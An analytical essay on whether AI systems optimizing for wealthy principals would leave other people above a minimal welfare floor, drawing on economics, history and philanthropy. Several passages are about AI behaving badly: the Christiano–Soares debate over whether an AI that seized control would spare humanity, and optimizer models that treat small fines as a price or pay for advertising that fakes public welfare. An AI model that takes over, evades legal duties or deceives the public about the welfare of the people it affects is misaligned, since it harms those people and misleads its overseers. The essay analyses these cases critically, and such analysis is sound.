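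Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. Unless robots are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to grow faster than labour forever, so investors would always have to find another machine worth building. Better AI makes that harder in one way, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year and investors want a 3 per cent return, it has to earn 33 per cent. Once new machines earn less than that, investors stop adding to the stock. Capital's share might then settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

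This is a good objection to a share of exactly zero, but less reassuring about wages. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do the same job better or for less, and workers competing with those newer machines have to match their price. If robots were perfect substitutes for workers, an hour of human work would be worth the price of having a robot do it, which could be a lot or almost nothing. Albrecht's further claim that perfect substitutes would make labour worthless is therefore imprecise.

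Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about policy. They want a global, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers would respond by building fewer machines, which would reduce wages as long as workers and machines still complement each other. This objection would lose its force under full automation, since there would be few wages left to reduce.

Ben Thompson is more optimistic in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, though abundance alone gives the robots' owners no reason to share. His better argument is that people will still want things made by other people. Farming employed 81 per cent of American workers in 1810 and 1 per cent two centuries later, and new jobs replaced the old ones. Some future jobs might be work that customers value because a human does it, such as art, podcasts or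 companionship.

Even a very capable robot can't compete for work that is valued because a person does it, so owners who wanted such work would still depend on other people. But a few thousand owners might pay lavishly for live musicians and still have no use for most of the world's population.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often argue that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose a robot can clean ten rooms or test 100 circuits in an hour, while a person can clean one room or test one circuit. The robot is better at both jobs, but each room it cleans means ten fewer circuits tested, while each room the person cleans means only one fewer. The person has a comparative advantage in cleaning because they give up less of the other job to do it.

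The robot's owner and the person can both gain if the owner pays the person the value of five circuit tests for each room cleaned. Without the trade, the owner would give up ten tests to have the room cleaned, and the person could earn the value of only one. Any payment between one and ten tests makes both better off.

The top of that range limits the person's wage, because the owner will never pay more than it would cost to use the robot. If robots rent for $50 an hour, a person who cleans one room an hour can earn up to $5. If competition and better technology lower the rent to $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. The owner may not hire the person at all, since supervision and insurance could easily cost more than 10 cents an hour.

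Low wages would not matter if everything else became equally cheap. Cleaning would, and so would anything robots can make from abundant materials. But food needs land and energy, which the owners may want for solar panels and data centres. If a day's food still costs $5, 80 cents won't buy it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI did his job better and "for less than it costs me to eat".

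Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people can do better by trading than by not trading, but not that they can live on what they earn. Someone with a farm could ignore the robots and grow food as before. Someone who rents a home and owns no land doesn't have that option, and may become worse off as the owners' demand for land raises the rent.

With a welfare floor, even the gains from trade may go to the principals. Suppose the floor requires the system to bring everyone's income up to $20 a day. If a person earns 80 cents, the system adds $19.20. If the person's wage doubles, the system adds only $18.40, and the principals keep the other 80 cents. The person would have no financial reason to work unless the system paid extra. Most people would not clean rooms for eight hours for an extra 80 cents, and no employer would offer more than the work was worth, so the system would leave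 them at the floor with nothing to do.

Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he doubts that human control and today's property rights would survive such a change. He argues that if they did, people without capital would live on charity or die. He counts government redistribution as charity once its recipients have no leverage.

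## Would principals' own concern for others lift them above the floor?

If people without capital end up living on charity, as Mowshowitz expects, their standard of living depends on how much the owners want to give them. The saturation argument assumes that the system's objective gives others' welfare no weight beyond the floor. But people often care about strangers, and an objective that covered everything the principals want would include that concern.

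### Transfers that the giver wants too

Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, imagine a community of two people. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Suppose Mutt would at first give up $1.20 of his own spending for Jeff to have another dollar. If he gives Jeff a dollar, both are better off. He keeps giving until another dollar for Jeff is worth no more to him than a dollar of his own.

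An arrangement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Economists had usually treated redistribution as a question of fairness, separate from efficiency. Hochman and Rodgers argue that if the rich care about the poor, an economy with no redistribution may be inefficient, because it lacks transfers that both rich and poor would welcome.

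A principal can care about others and still give them nothing above the floor. If the first dollar for Jeff were worth only 90 cents to Mutt, Mutt would give nothing, even though he cares about Jeff. Likewise, in the earlier worked example, a weight on others' welfare changed nothing until it exceeded the floor's shadow price.

What the rich care about also matters. In *The Simple Politics of Distributional Preference* (1977), Hochman and Rodgers note that some taxpayers want everyone to have a minimum of food, housing and medical care. A decent welfare floor fully satisfies that wish, so principals with only this kind of concern would add nothing to it. Other taxpayers support welfare programmes for selfish reasons, such as expecting to need the money one day or being farmers who sell more food because of food stamps. Principals who own most of an economy would have little use for either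 benefit, so they may choose less redistribution than voters support today.

### Does giving grow with wealth?

Suppose the principals have R units, keep c of them and give t to others. They want to make

log c + a log t

as large as possible, where a is the weight they put on others and log is the natural logarithm. With logarithms, doubling an amount always adds the same satisfaction, so each extra unit matters less the more there already is. The next unit is worth 1/c to the principals if they keep it and a/t if they give it away. The two are equal when t is a times c, so others get aR/(1 + a).

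If a is 0.01, others get one unit for every hundred that the principals keep. When R is 10,000, others get about 99, well above a floor of 40. When R is 1,000,000, they get 9,901. The floor binds only while R is below 4,040. Others' share of the total stays the same as R grows, so they gain from a larger R, unlike in the earlier worked example.

The result changes if each extra unit the principals keep is worth as much to them as the last. Suppose they want to maximize c + b log t, where c is what they keep and t is what others get. The next unit they keep is always worth 1 and the next unit they give is worth b/t, so they would choose to give others b regardless of the total, R. If b is 60, others get 60 whether the total is 10,000 or 1,000,000. If b is 20, the floor of 40 binds however large the total is.

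| What the principals maximize | Others get when R is 10,000 | Others get when R is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log c + 0.01 log t | 99 | 9,901 |
| c + 60 log t | 60 | 60 |
| log c + 0.001t | 9,000 | 999,000 |
| c + 0.01t | 40 (the floor) | 40 (the floor) |

Hochman and Rodgers allow for the first two patterns. In one case Mutt gives Jeff a fixed sum, and in another he gives a fixed proportion of the gap between their incomes. If Mutt gives $350 when the gap is $7,000, and his income then rises to $100,000, he still gives $350 in the first case but $4,850 in the second.

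In the third row of the table, the most hopeful one, the principals keep 1,000 for themselves and everything beyond that goes to others. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to expect something like this. People's wants for themselves usually satiate faster than their altruistic wants, so anyone with even a weak wish to do good should spend most of a vast fortune on it. But the essay also gives a reason for doubt, which is that selfish wants may not satiate. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect coins.

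### The free-rider problem

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman described a problem with leaving poverty relief to charity. Poverty distressed him, but he wrote, "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation" (quoted in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, 2026). People might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but contribute nothing without that assurance. Hochman and Rodgers expect Mutt to give voluntarily when he is the only rich person. In a large community, each rich person can wait for the others to pay, and Hochman and Rodgers see this as a reason for the government to tax them all.

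The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. He assumes that welfare is logarithmic in income and that each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together.

1. A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant's welfare as for a noble's. But the noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself, so giving the dollar away is worth one cent to him. He keeps it.
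2. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble also costs him a dollar, but it gives the peasants $1,000. That is worth $10 to him, so he votes for the tax.
3. He wants the tax to rise until the peasants as a group have as much as the nobles. Each noble then has 45 per cent less than before, and each peasant has five and a half times as much.

No noble gives anything, yet all of them want to give almost half of their income if the others do too. Christiano calls such redistribution a moral public good, meaning something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it.

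If people saw poverty relief this way, we might expect governments to bind one another to generous foreign aid, as they did to phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries do have a target of 0.7 per cent of national income, but nothing enforces it. Christiano replies that binding international agreements are rare on any subject, so the lack of one on aid is weak evidence of how much people care. This is reasonable, but his nobles are still only an illustration, and he has no evidence that real voters resemble them.

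Forethought applies the idea to a far richer world, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Everyone values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared goal. If they act separately, each person fills a galaxy with copies and gets a value of 1,000. If they all fund the shared goal instead, each gets a value of 1 from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000,000 in total. They are all a thousand times better off by their own standards, although none of them is especially altruistic.

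But each of them could do better by cheating. Someone who builds copies while the other 999,999 fund the shared goal gets 1,000,999 instead of 1,000,000. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would block it. Forethought also models a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect once 90 per cent have signed. Each signer pays $1 towards a shared goal, and each person values a dollar spent on that goal at one cent. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because people hope that enough others will sign without them. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the goal at a thousandth of a cent, it almost never succeeds, even though each of them would get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

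### Would a shared AI system remove the free-riding?

A government can solve the nobles' problem by taxing them. A single AI system that controlled all of the principals' resources could do the same, because no principal would have a separate fortune to withhold. If it maximized the sum of the nobles' satisfaction, it would count each dollar given to the peasants a thousand times, once for every noble who cares, and would give the peasants almost half of the nobles' income.

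This can determine whether the floor binds. In the worked example with R = 100, k = 2 and a floor of 40, a single principal who values each unit of others' resources at 0.008 units of his own leaves them at the floor. If a system serves a hundred such principals and adds up their satisfaction, the combined weight is 0.8, which exceeds the shadow price of 0.68. Others then get 100, and the principals keep 40 between them instead of 85.3. Every principal prefers this plan, assuming they divide what they keep equally.

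The principals' concern for others would lift those others above the floor only if the designers put that concern into the objective. A system that measured success by the principals' wealth would leave it out. A system that inferred it from each principal's charitable giving would also leave it out, since Christiano's nobles give nothing. The system would have to infer what the nobles want from what they would choose for all of them together.

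If the system charged principals according to how much they said they cared about others, they might falsely claim indifference to save money. Forethought also considers the possibility that people could use advanced technology to alter their own minds so that they really stop caring and leave the rest to pay. Charging every principal the same amount would remove this incentive for a principal of average concern, but one who cared nothing for others would be worse off and might insist on a separate system. If each principal had a separate system, the free-riding would return.

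The number of principals also matters. When people value both their own goods and the shared goal linearly, coordination helps only if the number of people exceeds the ratio of the value they place on their own goods to the value they place on the shared goal. The million galaxy owners, with a ratio of a thousand, meet this condition. Ten owners of an AI company with the same preferences would not, and they would fund only their own copies. The saturation argument is therefore most worrying when very few people share power. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and concludes that it is better for many people to share power.

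### A single ruler, a fixed budget and the wrong goal

A single ruler has nobody to coordinate with. One with the galaxy owners' preferences would spend everything on copies.

However, a ruler whose selfish wants are limited could give more to a shared goal than a group would. Suppose there are 100 units, and each person can use only one for themselves, which they value at 1, and values each unit spent on the goal at 0.05. A ruler keeps 1 unit and spends 99 on the goal. If ten people own the 100 units and agree to give together, each unit a person gives brings ten units to the goal, which that person values at 0.5. That is less than the value of the first unit they keep, so each keeps one and the goal gets 90. In most of the cases that Forethought examines, spending on shared goals is highest when many people coordinate, and a single ruler does at least as well as many people who do not.

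Forethought also offers an argument that could persuade even a lone ruler. In a large enough universe, many distant decision-makers may reason as the ruler does, so choosing the shared goal would be evidence that a vast number of others were choosing it too. The argument requires a ruler with unusual views about rational choice. The shared goal would also have to appeal to minds across the universe, which makes it less likely to be the comfort of people on Earth.

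Coordination does not change how much people give if they set aside a fixed part of their budget for others. It makes each dollar achieve more, but Forethought observes that donors rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar. Others still gain as the principals grow richer if the principals give a fixed share of their income, but not if they give a fixed sum.

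A more serious problem is that principals can agree on a goal that has little to do with the people below them. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on everyone's shared goal at 0.0001. Joining a billion fellow nationalists is worth 10 million to this person, while joining all ten billion people is worth only 1 million, so the nationalists cooperate only with each other. People might also coordinate to punish wrongdoers harshly or to turn large parts of space into nature reserves.

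Even a benevolent goal can work against people who already exist. Suppose the principals agree to create as much happiness as possible, and a unit of energy produces more happiness in a new digital mind than in a living person. Whatever living people had above the floor would then produce more happiness if it went to digital minds, so the system would push living people down to the floor for altruistic reasons.

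### Is a tiny amount of kindness enough?

Christiano has debated Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, about how little concern would be enough. They were discussing whether an AI that had seized control of the world would spare humanity, but much of their disagreement is about how people treat weaker creatures.

Christiano thinks that humans care a little about what weak creatures want, and would together use much more than a millionth of their resources to help them get it. A millionth of the Sun's light is about 2,000 times what reaches Earth. He sees no good reason to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind than humans. Humans are the only intelligent species we know, and they have some kindness. A mind with many jumbled preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. He does not find this very reassuring, and puts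 the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still kill them if that helped it do something else, as people do with cows.

Soares agrees that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubts that even humans care about weaker creatures in the way Christiano's argument requires. Soares might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. His other values, such as friendship, would shape how he helped the fish.

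Christiano replies that if people saw that the creatures disliked their help, most would try something else. Respecting what others want usually includes letting them run their own lives. Soares answers that the creatures might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI would keep humans alive and alter them instead of killing them.

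*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, gives more examples of help that nobody would want. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, but they expect that an AI would not care about humans at all.

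Christiano has the stronger argument when the benefactors are human. Principals share most of their psychology with the people they would be helping and can ask them what they want, so they are unlikely to badly misjudge what would help.

Milder forms of unwanted help are common. Hochman and Rodgers point out that donors who care about what the poor eat will prefer to subsidize food rather than give cash. Suppose the principals spend 100 on housing and schooling that they approve of, and the recipients would exchange it all for 45 in cash. The principals would put the recipients far above a floor of 40, but the recipients would put themselves barely above it. A system that could influence people's tastes might also close this gap by teaching the recipients to want what the principals provide.

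### What people give in experiments

In a dictator game, a player divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player keeps it all. In *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014) varied the price of giving in this game, using a large and varied sample of Americans. The player gives up $2 for each dollar the stranger receives at a price of 2, and 50 cents at a price of one half.

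Changing the price of giving makes it possible to distinguish how much players care about the stranger from how they trade equality against the total payout. As giving gets more expensive, players who focus on efficiency spend less on the stranger, while players who focus on equality spend more to stop the stranger from falling behind. A player with preferences log c + a log t is exactly between the two and spends the same share at any price.

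Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv then worked with Daniel Markovits to study people likely to become powerful. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes the experiment, which compared 208 Yale Law School students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under who were broadly representative of the population. According to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, 79.8 per cent of the law students preferred a higher total to equality, against 49.8 per cent of the comparison group. The law students were also more often selfish and less often fair-minded, which meant giving the stranger's payoff the same weight as their own.

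The experiment included two groups that The Practice calls intermediate elites: undergraduates at Berkeley and highly educated, wealthy Americans. They fell between the other groups on efficiency, but were more often selfish than the law students. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues find a similar pattern among MBA students, who choose more unequal distributions of earnings than the average American. The MBA students also respond strongly when redistribution reduces total earnings, while representative samples hardly respond.

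If future principals resemble these students, their generosity will depend heavily on how much they must give up to help. They would help a lot when it takes little from them, as with a drug formula that anyone can copy, but much less during a shortage, when they want every chip or megawatt that others use.

It is hard to know how well an experiment with students predicts what the owners of an economy would do. The Yale results did match later behaviour to some extent, since students who focused on equality were more likely to take jobs at non-profits. The Practice questions the researchers' suggestion that elite preferences explain why American policy has done so little about inequality. The law students identified as Democrats rather than Republicans by more than ten to one, so a concern for efficiency did not stop them from supporting the party that favours more redistribution.

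### What the very rich give

According to Forethought's 2025 essay, billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. If their wealth earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, they give away about 6 per cent of their income, or 0.3 per cent of their wealth. The essay adds that richer people don't generally give a larger share than poorer people, and that within rich countries they may give a smaller one. This is evidence against the third row of the table, in which the principals soon have enough and give away the rest.

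It fits the first row better. If principals gave others 0.3 per cent of everything they had, others would rise above a floor of 40 once R exceeded about 13,000. The 0.3 per cent is generous to the principals because philanthropy also pays for concert halls and university buildings, but it covers only a single year's donations and so leaves out what billionaires will give later in life or in their wills.

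Some owners of AI companies have promised far more. The seven cofounders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. Sataua estimated in October 2026 that the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). Pollard puts it at $112 billion at the company's November IPO price (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

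A person with the preferences in the first row would have to put four times as much weight on others as on themselves to give away 80 per cent. It is more likely that extra money for themselves quickly matters less to the founders as they get richer. After giving away $112 billion, they would still have $28 billion in shares, an average of $4 billion each.

The pledges are not legally binding. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing with the stock market regulator describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and most of their shares may be locked up until late 2027. The pledges are therefore much weaker evidence of what principals would do with an economy than $112 billion in completed donations would be.

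Employees are closer to giving. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can put the shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities.

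Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the rise of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, about three-quarters of what all billionaires now give. Non-profits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope to receive some of it, so a good part may go to causes other than the living standards of the people whom AI systems affect.

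Anthropic has gone further with its own shares than its founders have with theirs. It has already put 5 per cent of the company, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not announced when it will start paying out.

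## Do law, reputation and the threat of revolt keep others above the floor?

A revocable pledge protects other people only while the giver wants to keep it. But the powerful have often left others more than the minimum without being especially generous. Fear of revolt, legal duties and concern for reputation could each explain this, and each might also lead an AI system with selfish principals to leave others above the floor. Historical incomes give some idea of how much the powerful took when they could.

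### How close did past elites come to taking everything?

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, imagine a society of 100 people who each need 10 units of income to live. Total income is 1,050. Ninety-nine people get 10 each, and one rich person gets the remaining 60. If total income rises to 2,000 and the 99 still get 10 each, the rich person gets 1,010. The example is the saturation argument with one principal and a floor at bare subsistence.

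The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. In the example it rises from 4.7 to 49.5. Both figures are the highest possible at that level of income if nobody is to fall below subsistence. Milanovic and his coauthors call the line through all such maximums the inequality possibility frontier. If average income is α times subsistence and the elite is very small, the maximum Gini is

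100 × (α − 1)/α.

The maximum possible Gini is 0 when everyone is at subsistence, 50 when average income is twice subsistence, and 90 when it is ten times subsistence. The extraction ratio is a society's actual Gini divided by this maximum. At 100 per cent, a tiny elite has the whole surplus and everyone else is at the floor.

Milanovic and colleagues calculated this ratio for 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947. The average was 76.8 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for the countries that now occupy roughly the same territories. Four of the 28 societies, all of which they describe as colonies, were at or above 100 per cent.

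| Society | Year | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Moghul India | 1750 | 113% |
| New Spain (Mexico and nearby regions) | 1790 | 106% |
| Maghreb | 1880 | 101% |
| Kenya | 1927 | 100% |
| France | 1788 | 76% |
| Roman Empire | 14 | 75% |
| England and Wales | 1801 | 61% |
| Java | 1924 | 48% |

A ratio above 100 per cent should be impossible. Errors in the income figures or a subsistence line set too high for a warm country could explain it. People can also live below subsistence for a while by borrowing or selling what they own. Milanovic and his coauthors also raise the possibility that some people in Moghul India and New Spain were dying of hunger and forced labour. If so, the rulers there did not treat even subsistence as a limit.

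Slave colonies, which are not among the 28 societies, were also close to the maximum. *How Much Can Elites Extract?* (Irarrázaval, 2026) estimates that the elites of Jamaica in the 1770s and Haiti in 1780 received practically all income above subsistence. Enslaved people made up more than 90 per cent of the population in both places.

A ratio well below 100 per cent doesn't prove that most people were above the floor. If 70 people in the earlier society with an income of 2,000 get 10 each and the other 30 share the remaining 1,300 equally, the Gini is 35 and the extraction ratio is 71 per cent, close to the historical average. Yet seven in ten people have nothing above the minimum. The ratio is lower than before only because the surplus is divided among 30 people instead of going to one.

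*A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, 2025) estimates incomes class by class. The largest class in each empire, which contained more than half of the population, had incomes about 80 per cent above physical subsistence in the Roman Empire around 165 and about 37 per cent above it in Han China around the year 2. About one person in six or seven lived at physical subsistence. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about the size of each class, but they suggest that most subjects of both empires were poor but above the floor.

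### How reliable are the numbers?

Most of the historical Ginis come from social tables, which list a society's classes with an estimated size and average income for each. These tables leave out income differences within a class, such as those between a prosperous farmer and a ruined one. Modalsli (2011), in *Inequality and growth in the very long run*, recalculates the Ginis on the assumption that incomes varied within each class about as much as they do within modern occupations. This raises the Gini for Byzantium around the year 1000 from 41 to 64 and the one for China in 1880 from 24 to 56.

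The correction would make past elites look even more extractive, but it is probably too large for the poorest societies. If nobody in Byzantium fell below subsistence, its Gini could be at most 44, so a Gini of 64 would mean that many Byzantines lived below the subsistence line or that the line is too high. When Modalsli rules out incomes below subsistence, the estimates for Byzantium and Kenya fall sharply.

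The number of classes in a social table seems to be a less serious worry. *Estimating historical inequality from social tables* compared 108 tables and found no systematic link between the number of classes and the inequality a table implies. But grouping the poorest people together can hide differences among them.

The extraction ratio also depends on the choice of subsistence line. Alfani and colleagues put the ratio at 69 per cent for Rome, 80 per cent for Han China and 89 per cent for the Aztec Empire. The Roman figure is based on a line of $300 a year in 1990 prices, which is assumed to cover physical subsistence. With the $400 line that historians also use, which covers a little more than physical needs, Rome's ratio would be about 83 per cent. Rankings of societies are therefore more trustworthy than any single ratio.

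### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

The average Gini was 45.7 in the 28 pre-industrial societies and is 41.1 in their modern counterparts. The extraction ratio fell from 77 to 44 per cent mainly because incomes grew, which raised the average maximum Gini from roughly 60 to 93. If the modern countries still had a Gini of 45.7, their ratio would be about 49 per cent. The higher maximum therefore accounts for about 28 of the 33 percentage points by which the ratio fell, and lower inequality accounts for about 5.

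But the 28 points still count against the saturation argument. When an economy grows and its Gini stays the same, poorer people get part of the new surplus. Suppose that total income in the society of 100 people rises from 1,050 to 2,000 and the Gini stays at 4.7. Everyone's income then grows by 90 per cent, the 99 poorer people go from 10 to 19 each, and the extraction ratio drops from 100 per cent to just under 10. An optimizer working for the rich person would have kept the others at 10 and let the Gini rise to 49.5.

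Irarrázaval measures this more directly by subtracting subsistence from everyone's income and calculating the richest 1 per cent's share of what remains. In 1820, average world income was about $1,100 a year in 2011 prices, and subsistence required about $600, leaving a surplus of $50,000 for every 100 people. The richest of those 100 received about 18 per cent of total income, or $19,800. Subtracting $600 for that person's own subsistence leaves $19,200, which is 38 per cent of the surplus.

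Using separate figures for each country, Irarrázaval estimates that the top 1 per cent's share of the surplus was 40 per cent in 1820, 37 per cent in 1920 and 21 per cent in 2022. Their share of total income was about 18 per cent in both 1820 and 2022. The middle 40 per cent of the population gained from about 1880, but the poorer half gained only after 1920. Irarrázaval credits democracy, labour rights and the end of colonial rule. The timing fits, although employers' growing need for skilled workers could explain some of the change.

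The improvement looks smaller if the minimum rises as a society gets richer. *The Inequality Possibility Frontier* (Milanovic 2013) allows for such a social minimum. If it had risen in proportion to average income, the maximum Gini would not have changed, and the extraction ratio would have fallen only from 77 to about 69 per cent. The right measure for an AI system depends on whether its designers keep the welfare floor constant or raise it as the economy grows.

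### Did fear of revolt restrain rulers?

Milanovic and colleagues say an elite might not take the whole surplus because people may rebel and policing them uses resources. Suppose a revolt would destroy 200 units of the rulers' property. Giving the villages another unit of grain lowers the chance of revolt by one percentage point, which saves the rulers 2 units on average, so they send the grain. Spending another unit on soldiers lowers the chance by only 0.3 points, which saves 0.6 units on average, so they hire no more soldiers.

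Now suppose that drones and surveillance make spending on security ten times as effective. Each unit spent on security then saves 6, so the rulers pay for security before they send grain. Once security has reduced the chance of revolt to almost nothing, sending grain would barely reduce it further, so the rulers stop. The threat of revolt therefore protects people only if keeping them content costs the rulers less than controlling them.

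High extraction seems to be dangerous for rulers. According to Alfani and colleagues, the provinces that joined the Spaniards against the Aztec empire were those from which it extracted the most. Rebellion and civil war also broke out in Han China soon after the date of their estimate. They suggest that heavy extraction had left parts of the country less able to withstand famines and floods, but they call the wider link between inequality and collapse speculative. For the period since 1960, Milanovic finds that civil conflicts last longer and kill more people in countries with higher extraction ratios. Poverty might partly explain this, since the way the ratio is calculated tends to make it high in poor countries, and many poor countries also have long wars.

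None of this shows that rulers took less because they feared revolt. In 1780, Haiti's planters were taking nearly everything from the people they had enslaved, who began a successful revolution eleven years later. The planters either didn't foresee the revolt or thought they could win. An AI system with better forecasts might have advised them to leave people more, but it might also have told them how many soldiers they needed to put down a revolt.

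Colonial rulers may have taken so much partly because they could often call on troops from elsewhere. In *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, Milanovic (2018) uses a larger set of 41 social tables and again finds strong evidence that colonial elites were more extractive. But these elites also had less reason to share with local people, so the pattern alone doesn't show which cause mattered more.

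### Why did elites share the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why rulers who fear a revolt may not be able to prevent it by paying people. Suppose poor people can organise a revolt only about one year in ten, when a lost war or a bad harvest has weakened the government, and would keep the peace for 10 units a year. The rulers can pay 10 this year, but the poor know that the rulers will have no reason to pay next year, once the danger has passed. They therefore value a promise of 100 units over ten years at only about 10, and may revolt anyway.

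Rulers facing a temporary threat of revolt can make a promise of future payments believable by giving poor people the vote, because poor people can then help decide next year's taxes, and a vote is harder to take away than a payment. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote for this reason, and that large programmes of redistribution followed. By the same logic, a permanent threat would make the vote unnecessary, because everybody would know that the rulers had to pay every year.

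In the terms of the saturation argument, the vote raises the floor and also turns some non-principals into principals, because it adds them to the group whose goals the government serves.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Foreign revolutions are useful evidence because domestic reformers didn't cause them. But Democratic Audit notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

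Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, studies extensions of the vote around the world and separates those based on class from those that included women. Statistics and the reformers' explanations support the view that elites gave poorer men the vote in response to revolutionary threats. Women's suffrage seems instead to have come from electoral competition between existing parties, which supported it when they expected women to vote for them.

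In the main rival explanation, elites extend the vote without being threatened. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* that when only a few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for individual voters, and members of the elite who get no favours lose out. With a large electorate, favours become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering programmes that benefit almost everyone. If those programmes are valuable enough, most of the elite will want more people to vote. Lizzeri and Persico apply this argument to Britain's nineteenth-century reforms.

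The two explanations could both be right about different reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the first proposition of their formal model in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The problem that rulers can't make believable promises doesn't depend on the details of that proposition.

### A legal duty is a higher floor

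Once people have political power, they can pass laws that require the powerful to treat them better. Suppose the law requires the AI system in the earlier worked example, with R = 100 and k = 2, to leave others at least 60 instead of 40. If the system obeys, others get exactly 60. That is 50% more than before, which may matter a great deal to them, but the legal duty gives the system no reason to give them more.

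The principals now keep 71 units instead of 85.3, so they would give up as much as 14.3 units to get the law repealed. The shadow price has also risen from 0.68 to 0.74. A more demanding law gives the principals a stronger reason to fight it, evade it or argue about what it means.

The size of the penalty also matters. If the law imposes a fine of 0.5 for every unit by which others fall short of 60, the principals do better by leaving others at 40 and paying the fine of 10, which leaves them with 75.3 instead of the 71 they would keep by complying. Others reach 60 only if the expected fine is at least 0.74 per unit. If the authorities notice half of all violations, the fine has to be about 1.48 per unit. An optimizer will compare the expected fine with what its principals would lose by complying, so it will treat a legal duty with too small a penalty as a price.

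Others may end up slightly above the legal minimum if the system can't predict results exactly. If their welfare could turn out up to 5 units higher or lower than planned, and the law tolerates no shortfall, the system has to aim for 65 to guarantee the minimum of 60. Others then get 65 on average. The system can reduce this margin as its forecasts improve.

A law can also tie what others receive to what the principals gain. If a 10 per cent tax on the principals' earnings funds payments to everyone else, those payments total 100 when the principals earn 1,000 and 1,000 when they earn 10,000. The system will still pay exactly 10 per cent, but others benefit from growth. With a fixed minimum, they benefit only if somebody keeps raising it.

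### Goodwill and the appearance of goodwill

A company that treats people well may find it easier to hire staff, win customers and get permission to build. If these rewards keep growing as others become better off, they can make the floor slack. To do so, they have to exceed the floor's shadow price, like the weight on others' welfare in the earlier example. Goodwill worth 0.8 units for each unit that others receive would be enough.

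But goodwill depends on what the public believes. Suppose the principals earn the same 0.8 for each unit of welfare that the public thinks others have, up to a level of 100. Raising others' real welfare from 40 to 100 takes about 45 units from the principals. Convincing the public with an advertising campaign that others are at 100 takes 6 units. The system will run the campaign and leave others at 40.

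The same prediction follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Here the objective includes the appearance of welfare but not welfare itself, so if both use the same resources, the system sacrifices actual welfare to improve the appearance of it. Powerful AI could make this worse by producing more persuasive advertising or identifying which kinds of hardship the public never notices.

Reputation protects people more reliably when they can check for themselves how they are treated. A worker knows what a company pays, and a tenant knows whether the heating works. But they may not know who is responsible for a problem, and they can punish a company only if they can withhold something it wants, such as their work, money, votes or consent.

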